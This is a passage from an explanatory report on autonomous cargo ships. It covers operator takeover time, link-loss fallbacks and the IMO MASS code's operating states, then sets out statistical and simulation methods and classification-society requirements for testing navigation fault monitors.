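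Under the code, operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation and take control, but this provision gives no figure. A designer can estimate one by adding up the time each step takes. Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to notice the alert, 90 to understand it and 20 to decide, and the ship then needs 60 seconds to turn clear, for a total of 190 seconds. On a collision course, the cargo ship and the ferry in the earlier crossing example would close by 0.9 nautical miles in that time. An alert that sounds when the ferry is half a mile away is too late for a person to help, so the ship has to act by itself.

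The operator may also be busy. Suppose each ship needs attention for 20 minutes of an eight-hour watch, at random times. When a ship requests help, an operator with three ships is already dealing with another one about 8 per cent of the time. With ten ships the figure is 32 per cent, and it would be higher in fog, because many ships would request help at once. The IMO code recommends that workstations handling several ships be able to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation.

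### When the link fails

A ship that loses the link to its operator can no longer call on the operator for help, just when it may need to. It first has to detect that the link has failed. If it expects a message every second and one in ten goes missing at random, treating five missed messages in a row as a failure would cause a false alarm about once every 31 hours. Waiting for ten would reduce that to about once in 350 years, and at ten knots the ship would travel 51 metres during the wait. Real losses come in bursts, for instance under a bridge, so designers have to measure them on the route.

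The code recommends that no single failure reduce the capacity of the link, and that the most important data be sent first when capacity falls. If the link still degrades too far, the ship should enter a fallback state, but only when necessary, since a ship that stopped wherever it lost contact could block a channel. After a security incident that cuts communication, the ship should stay in its fallback state until secure contact returns. If attackers have compromised the remote operations centre, the ship should either do the same or accept control from another location.

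This protects the ship from false orders, but it may also let someone who can jam the link force the ship into its fallback state. Designers should therefore assume that a fallback may begin at the worst point on the route.

### Showing confidence to the operator

Schmitz and Braun (2025), in *Trust your MUM*, interviewed 21 potential operators of a large autonomous underwater vehicle, including people from marine research, offshore energy and ship safety. The interviewees wanted to understand how the vehicle reached its decisions and to have a clear emergency procedure. One imagined it presenting its plan for the day, the weather, and its reasons for expecting to succeed. Another said that a mistake once a week would destroy trust.

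Interview participants were also more willing to delegate when they felt they still had control, even if they could not actually intervene. This suggests a danger, because a detailed display might make an operator feel in control without giving them any more control over the ship.

An inaccurate confidence figure can be worse than no figure. Suppose the ship displays 98 per cent confidence in each of 100 decisions in fog, but 20 of them are wrong. An operator who checks only decisions below 90 per cent will check none and catch no errors. An operator with no display who checks every fourth decision will catch about five errors. If the display gave figures below 90 per cent to most of the wrong decisions, the first operator would catch many more errors than the second.

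The best evidence comes from the doughnut-delivery experiment described earlier, in which online participants made better decisions when they could see two confidence indicators. But they had no ship to take over and no other vessels to watch. Schmitz and Braun did not measure performance, and they say their small sample can't represent operators in general. Neither study shows whether displaying confidence makes a remote operator faster or safer. A simulator experiment could show this if some runs displayed high confidence when it wasn't justified.

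Until there is such evidence, it seems sensible to show the operator why confidence is low and how much time is left to act, not just a percentage. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose adapting explanations to the operator's state, because too much information can overload someone who has to act quickly.

### What the IMO code asks for

The IMO code describes a ship's condition in terms of its operational envelope. Besides the sea conditions and traffic discussed earlier, the envelope should cover communications, the division of work between people and software, and the faults that designers can reasonably foresee. This leads to four states:

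- **Normal operation:** the ship is within its envelope.
- **Degraded state:** something has deviated from normal, such as a system outside its own limits, but the ship as a whole can remain within its envelope.
- **Fallback state:** the ship can't stay within its envelope and has entered a condition defined in advance.
- **Unsafe state:** the ship is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state, or is exceeding its capabilities, in a way that could directly cause an accident.

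The cargo ship is in a degraded state if its designers allowed for a weak thruster and useless cameras. If drift in its satellite positioning carries it out of the channel, it is in an unsafe state, even though its software still places it on the centreline. The code recommends an alert when a ship needs a fallback state or can't reach one, but this helps only if the ship detects the problem.

Designers should define in advance a testable way for the ship to enter and recover from each fallback state. A fallback should not create an intolerable risk, and depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time. If the ship goes outside its fallback states, a contingency plan applies. The code's terminology is not entirely consistent, because its chapter on system design also uses "fallback state" for continuing at reduced performance, which elsewhere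 could count as a degraded state.

A human master should remain responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. The master may work ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may share a voyage, though only one should be responsible at a time, and each needs time to understand the situation before taking over. The override for the navigation software should be simple, immediate and independent of the systems it controls.

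Under the code, the people managing the ship should also always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. This is a demanding standard for someone who supervises several ships or has just lost the link to one. The master would still be responsible for the cargo ship that drifted silently out of the channel, even though nothing on the display had given a reason to intervene.

MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that the code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory. *MASS Code*, from the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, says the code applies to cargo ships over 500 gross tons on international voyages. It therefore does not cover harbour ferries or small research vessels like the Mayflower.

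IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* reports that the Maritime Safety Committee plans to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to prepare a phase for gathering experience with the code. The committee meets from 14 to 18 December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*, 2026). Work on a binding version should follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032 through the international convention on safety at sea, SOLAS.

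Putting the MASS Code into practice may be harder than drafting it. In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (October 2026), Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the institute's group on autonomous ships, asks how a vessel can determine that it is approaching its limits and what evidence would show that its fallback is safe. He supports the code's decision to set goals rather than technical solutions, but warns that companies and regulators could interpret those goals differently.

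## Testing whether the self-assessment is right

The cargo ship can't compare its estimated position with its true one while under way. Engineers can do so in a test, because they either create the error themselves or measure the true position with better equipment. They can then count how often a monitor is right and find out whether it makes the ship safer.

### What to measure

Testers have to count missed alarms and false alarms, but the result depends on the unit they count in. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the minutes in which a fault is present may flag every fault for 95 per cent of its duration. Or it may flag 19 out of 20 equally long faults throughout and miss the twentieth entirely, which is far more dangerous. Testers therefore need to count whole faults as well as minutes.

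Warning time is the interval between the alarm and the last moment when the operator or the ship can still prevent harm. In the earlier example, the operator and the ship together needed 190 seconds. If testers create 100 faults and the monitor detects 95, but 15 of those alarms leave less than 190 seconds, the operator could have acted in time on only 80.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) compares a system with and without its monitor using three measures. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful performance lost. The combined runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested had a safety gain of about 0.1 and an availability cost of about 0.3, so the monitors discarded roughly three correct results for every wrong one.

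These measures can also give different errors different weights. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them on road vehicles because accuracy and similar scores treat every mistake as equally hazardous. For a ship, missing a ferry ahead should count for more than missing a boat moored behind a pier.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes tests that run each scenario twice, once with the monitor on and once with it off. The table gives invented results for 1,000 simulated voyages.

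| | Collision without monitor | No collision without monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with monitor | 6 | 2 |
| No collision with monitor | 14 | 978 |

The monitor reduced collisions from 20 to 8, but the paired results show that it also caused two new ones, perhaps by stopping the ship in front of another vessel. If it slowed or stopped the ship on 90 of the 978 voyages that were safe anyway, those 90 voyages count as lost availability.

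### Why most alarms can be false

As in the earlier radar example, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if faults are rare. ODiSAR's ferry test supplies realistic rates: a threshold that caught 95 per cent of disturbed forecasts also flagged 4.9 per cent of normal ones. Assume that a monitor with these rates makes one check a minute, and that one minute in 1,000 is bad. A day then has about 1.4 bad minutes and 1,439 good ones:

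Correct alarms: 0.95 × 1.44 = 1.4 a day

False alarms: 0.049 × 1,439 = 70 a day

Only about 2 per cent of the alarms are correct, though this figure is illustrative because the frequency of the checks and the share of bad minutes are both assumed. In the ferry test, the disturbance lasted about a third of each run, and with that share about 91 per cent of the alarms would be correct. A monitor that does very well in a test can therefore give mostly false alarms on an ordinary voyage.

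Crews already receive too many alarms. *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (Marine Link, 2026) describes a study by Lloyd's Register, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. The 11 vessels in the study recorded more than 40 million alarm-related events over more than 2,000 days. Marine Link reports that fewer than half of the vessels met the recommended limit of 30 alarms an hour, and that crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the circuits. A monitor that raises 70 false alarms a day adds about three an hour, so ten such monitors would use up almost the whole limit.

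Testers should count alarms from logs instead of asking the crew. On one cruise ship described in Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue*, the engineering officers estimated 22 alarms an hour, but the actual average was 105. A pilot project on a cruise ship cut the number of alarms by almost half in six months, according to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*.

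One remedy is a persistence rule, which raises the alarm only after several bad checks in a row. Suppose the bad minutes come as one ten-minute fault a week, and the rule requires three bad checks in a row. If the monitor's errors are independent from minute to minute, false alarms fall from about 490 a week to about one, the monitor still catches nearly every ten-minute fault, and roughly half of its alarms are correct. However, the average alarm comes after 3.3 checks instead of 1.05, and a ship at ten knots travels 700 metres in the extra two and a quarter minutes. The monitor will also usually miss a fault that lasts only two minutes.

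But errors often cluster. If all 490 false readings come from eight hours of unusual swell, the rule only delays one long false alarm by two minutes.

Corroboration requires a second monitor to agree with the first. If the two have the same error rates and their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 70 to about 3.5 a day and the share of correct alarms rises from 2 to 27 per cent, but the pair catches only 90 per cent of bad minutes. Agreement adds nothing if both monitors use the same echoes, as with the two radar monitors described earlier. Running both checks at the same moment adds no delay, but taking a new measurement, such as a radar range to a charted pier, does. The ship could respond to a single alarm by taking that measurement, and slow down only if it confirms the fault.

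### Creating faults on purpose

In fault injection, testers introduce a fault of known size at a known time. They can make the satellite position drift by 0.1 metres a second, make the compass repeat its last reading, or limit a thruster to 80 per cent of its ordered force. Because they know when the fault began, they can measure whether the monitor detected it and how long detection took. Repeating the test with thrust losses of 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent shows how small a fault the monitor can detect.

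An artificial fault may be easier to detect than a natural one. A tester can suddenly cut a thruster to 80 per cent of its thrust, which makes the residual jump, whereas a worn thruster may lose the same amount over months.

Simulation lets testers inject faults that would be dangerous at sea. ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024), published by the American Bureau of Shipping, another classification society, describe three levels:

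- **Model in the loop:** both the ship and its control functions are numerical models.
- **Software in the loop:** the actual control program runs on an emulated controller and steers a simulated ship.
- **Hardware in the loop:** the program runs on its final controller, which exchanges signals with a simulated ship through its real connections.

Testing with the real controller can reveal a timing error or a faulty connection that a numerical model leaves out, but the sea is simulated at all three levels.

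Testers can also search for failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) simulates a ship on a straight route with two others nearby, and looks for traffic patterns in which the first ship's collision-avoidance system fails to prevent a collision. The same kind of search could look for collisions that occur without an alarm. It can find weaknesses that random tests miss, but its results can't be used to estimate how often collisions would occur on ordinary voyages, because it selects difficult cases.

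The simulated traffic also has to behave realistically. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) introduces simulated vessels that follow waypoints and react to other vessels under the traffic rules. Its developers tested 4,049 critical scenarios, and mixed these vessels with others on recorded or hand-designed paths. They note that no standard exists for simulating interactive traffic. Two developers' success rates may therefore come from very different simulated traffic, which would make them impossible to compare.

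### Replay and sea trials

Replay feeds recorded sensor data from real voyages into the software. It works well for counting false alarms because the noise, clutter and traffic are real, and testers can repeat the run after every change. But the recorded ship does not respond to the software. If a monitor triggers a slowdown at minute 10, the recording continues at full speed, so testers can't see whether slowing down would have helped. Most recordings also contain few faults, so testers have to add their own.

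Sea trials test the software together with the real ship, water, communications and operators. But they are slow and expensive, and testers can't create a dangerous fault near other vessels.

In replay and at sea, testers still need a way to establish what the right answer was, which engineers call an oracle. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) lists oracle design as an unresolved problem for checks during operation. Testers can record a target boat's position by putting a precise satellite receiver on it, but they have no such record for every passing kayak.

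Lloyd's Register tested a camera-based system from Orca AI on a feeder container ship during a five-day voyage from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta. According to Clean Shipping International's *LR ASSESSES AI AS AN AID TO SAFETY AND DECARBONISATION* (2026), the trial compared the system's detections with radar, AIS and a visual watch, and the system picked up close-range targets and ones that are hard to detect. Such a comparison can show that cameras add something to the other sources, but it can't give a complete miss rate because it leaves out any boat that every source missed.

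The trial tested a detector, and five days would be even less adequate for testing a fault monitor. If faults occur at random and once a week on average, a five-day voyage has a 49 per cent chance of having none.

### From the simulator to the sea

A monitor's alarm rate can change sharply between the simulator and the sea, because its thresholds are set from the simulated noise. A monitor that checks once a minute and raises an alarm at three standard deviations gives about four false alarms a day. If the noise at sea has 1.5 times the simulated standard deviation, the same threshold gives about 65 a day.

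The designers can restore the old rate by raising the threshold by half, but the monitor then misses more faults. If a fault shifts the reading by 4.5 simulated standard deviations, each check has a 93 per cent chance of catching it in the simulator, but only a 50 per cent chance at sea with the higher threshold.

Testers can find such differences by carrying out the same manoeuvres in the simulator and at sea, then comparing the residuals and alarm rates. ABS accepts graphical comparisons, confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for checking a model. It also requires a plan that states which items will be tested physically and which in simulation. A close match in calm water is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in a storm.

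### How many trials a claim needs

If a monitor misses a share *p* of faults, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent faults is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a monitor with exactly that miss rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

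The claim therefore needs about 3,000 trials if the monitor misses no faults, about 4,700 if it misses one, and about 6,300 if it misses two.

Testing alone is impractical for showing that a failure rate is very low. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours for a critical function such as flight control. Showing by testing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years with a thousand ships running continuously.

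The 3,000 trials must also be independent. If testers collect 100 bad minutes in each of 30 fogs, and the monitor's success depends mainly on the fog, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. Thirty trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 9.5 per cent. Software changes can invalidate earlier results, so ABS requires testers to rerun simulation tests after an upgrade.

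Levy and Perl's statistical method, RoMA, can estimate an error rate even if no error occurs in the sample. It makes many slightly altered versions of one input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each version. It then fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often the confidence would cross a set limit. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1 per cent. If that means one percentage point, the error could be almost ten times the miss rate of 1 in 1,000 that the ship's testers want to verify. The result also depends on how the testers choose and alter the inputs, as Levy and Perl acknowledge.

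### Conditions nobody foresaw

Testers can sample only conditions that they can list, generate or find in recordings. If a share *u* of the faults at sea are of kinds that the tests did not include, the overall miss rate is:

(1 − u) × m_tested + u × m_untested

Suppose 1 per cent of faults are of untested kinds and the monitor misses half of those. If it also misses 0.1 per cent of faults of tested kinds, it misses about 0.6 per cent of all faults. Another 3,000 trials of the tested kinds would improve the estimate of the miss rate for those kinds, but would provide no information about how common untested kinds are or how often the monitor misses them. The theorems on out-of-distribution detection described earlier also rule out a guarantee that covers every case.

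A separate team can invent faults and hide them from the designers until the test. The test then shows how the monitor handles unexpected faults, but only those the team could imagine.

Operating records can help estimate *u*. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of fault seen exactly once by the total number of faults. If a fleet has recorded 200 faults and six kinds occurred only once, the chance that the next fault is of a new kind is about 3 per cent. The estimate assumes that future voyages resemble past ones, and it does not predict what the new fault will be or whether the monitor will catch it.

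### When two monitors miss the same fault

If two monitors each miss 1 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.01 per cent of faults. If every miss happens because fog blinds both monitors, the joint rate is 1 per cent and the second monitor adds no protection. Even a small overlap raises the joint rate substantially, as with the three compasses described earlier. If one miss in ten has a shared cause and the rest are independent, the joint rate is about 0.11 per cent.

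Verifying a joint rate of 0.01 per cent directly would take about 30,000 trials without a joint miss, but testers can look for shared causes with far fewer. In 1,000 trials, each monitor should miss about ten faults. If the misses are independent, the chance that both monitors miss the same fault in two or more trials is only about 1 in 200, so two joint misses are strong evidence of a shared cause. The trials have to include fog, because tests in clear weather can't reveal that fog blinds both monitors.

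### Who monitors the monitor

A monitor that has failed silently looks exactly like one that has found nothing wrong. Adding a second program to watch it helps only if that program works, so the second program needs checking too. Engineers can end this chain of checkers by making the last one so simple that they can examine and test nearly all of it.

Once a minute, such a checker on the cargo ship could measure the radar range to a charted pier beside the channel and compare it with the range calculated from the satellite position. It would raise an alarm if the two differed by more than 30 metres three times in a row. This rule takes only a few lines of code. By contrast, Levy and Perl report that exact verification is impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

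Building the checker separately, with different programmers and its own computer, power supply and sensor, makes it less likely to fail for the same reason as the main software. Both can still fail from a shared cause, such as an error in the chart or a misunderstanding in the specification that both teams received.

A simple rule like this one is crude. With a limit of 30 metres, it would detect the ship's drift after about seven minutes, well before the hull reaches the edge of the channel, but that limit is useless for docking. The checker can therefore supplement the more sensitive monitors but not replace them.

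The ship can test the checker under way by feeding it a false range and confirming that it raises an alarm. If the checker fails silently once in ten years on average, a yearly test leaves it out of action for about 5 per cent of the time. A daily test reduces this to about 0.01 per cent if someone can repair the checker at once.

Chance and colleagues also discuss combining evidence from different methods, such as mathematical proof and testing, to gain confidence when the results agree. They warn that even this may not be enough for systems that face very diverse conditions, which is a reason to keep evaluating those systems in operation.

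### What classification societies ask for

ABS grades each autonomous function by how serious a failure would be and how closely people supervise it. A navigation failure could endanger the cargo ship immediately, and nobody is aboard, so the risk is high even if the operator ashore watches continuously. ABS considers fully autonomous, uncrewed ships case by case, but its requirements show what evidence it wants for each function. Each level in the table also includes the requirements of the lower levels.

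| Risk | Tests of critical software | Evidence on learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Simulation or physical tests | Data sources and quality, separate training and test data, acceptance criteria, test results |
| Medium | Simulation and physical tests | Version records, performance monitoring with alarms, triggers for retraining |
| High | Simulation and physical tests | Risk assessment, broad simulations, trials that include damaged sensors, monitoring against a defined envelope |

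The envelope for a learned model has to cover the range and quality of its input data, as well as the weather and the ship's operations. ABS requires this envelope because developers can't test every condition. If the model leaves its envelope, the system has to raise an alert and respond, for example by entering a safe state or handing control to the operator.

ABS also requires developers to test the alarm systems by simulating sensor failures and to base the fault tests on hazards from the risk assessment. The final tests must include unlikely failures with severe consequences.

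For a learned model, the test data must be independent of the training data but have similar statistical properties. A good result therefore shows only that the model performs well in familiar conditions, and the developer needs the simulations and trials to learn how it performs in other conditions. The section on learned models sets no maximum rate for missed or false alarms. The developer documents the acceptance criteria and submits them to ABS for review.

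DNV's framework for autonomous and remotely operated ships, AROS, took effect on 1 January 2025. According to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, the developer has to identify the risks of the whole concept and its individual systems, then show how the design reduces them. The ship also has to meet functional requirements, which generally include monitoring for incidents that could cause harm and responding to them. DNV's *AROS class notation* says the aim is to be at least as safe as a conventional ship. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work at DNV, acknowledge that people have interpreted what safety requires inconsistently because detailed requirements and standard verification methods are lacking. They present AROS as a way to help fix this.

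Lloyd's Register's Maritime Autonomy Assurance Testbed combines simulation, live trials and structured data collection, according to the shipping magazine Naftika Chronika, which adds that regulators need to know what a system can't do and how it fails safely. Riviera's *Class collaborates to accelerate autonomous shipping* describes a project to provide input for Lloyd's Register's ShipRight procedures, covering machine learning and testing among other subjects. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cover validation before use and monitoring in operation.

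The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026) argues that the industry still lacks benchmarks and validation methods for AI in navigation and communication equipment, so approval bodies have to refuse applications or judge them by inconsistent criteria. The Commission is proposing new IMO standards, which gives it a reason to stress the gap. But in *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), an ABS vice president, also finds no common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation and suggests standardised virtual tests.

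Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. Testers would then calculate whether the system meets it. For the cargo ship, an authority might require the monitors to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 position errors above 25 metres, in a stated range of weather and traffic. The developer could then plan about 3,000 independent trials, and the certificate would have to name the conditions the trials covered.
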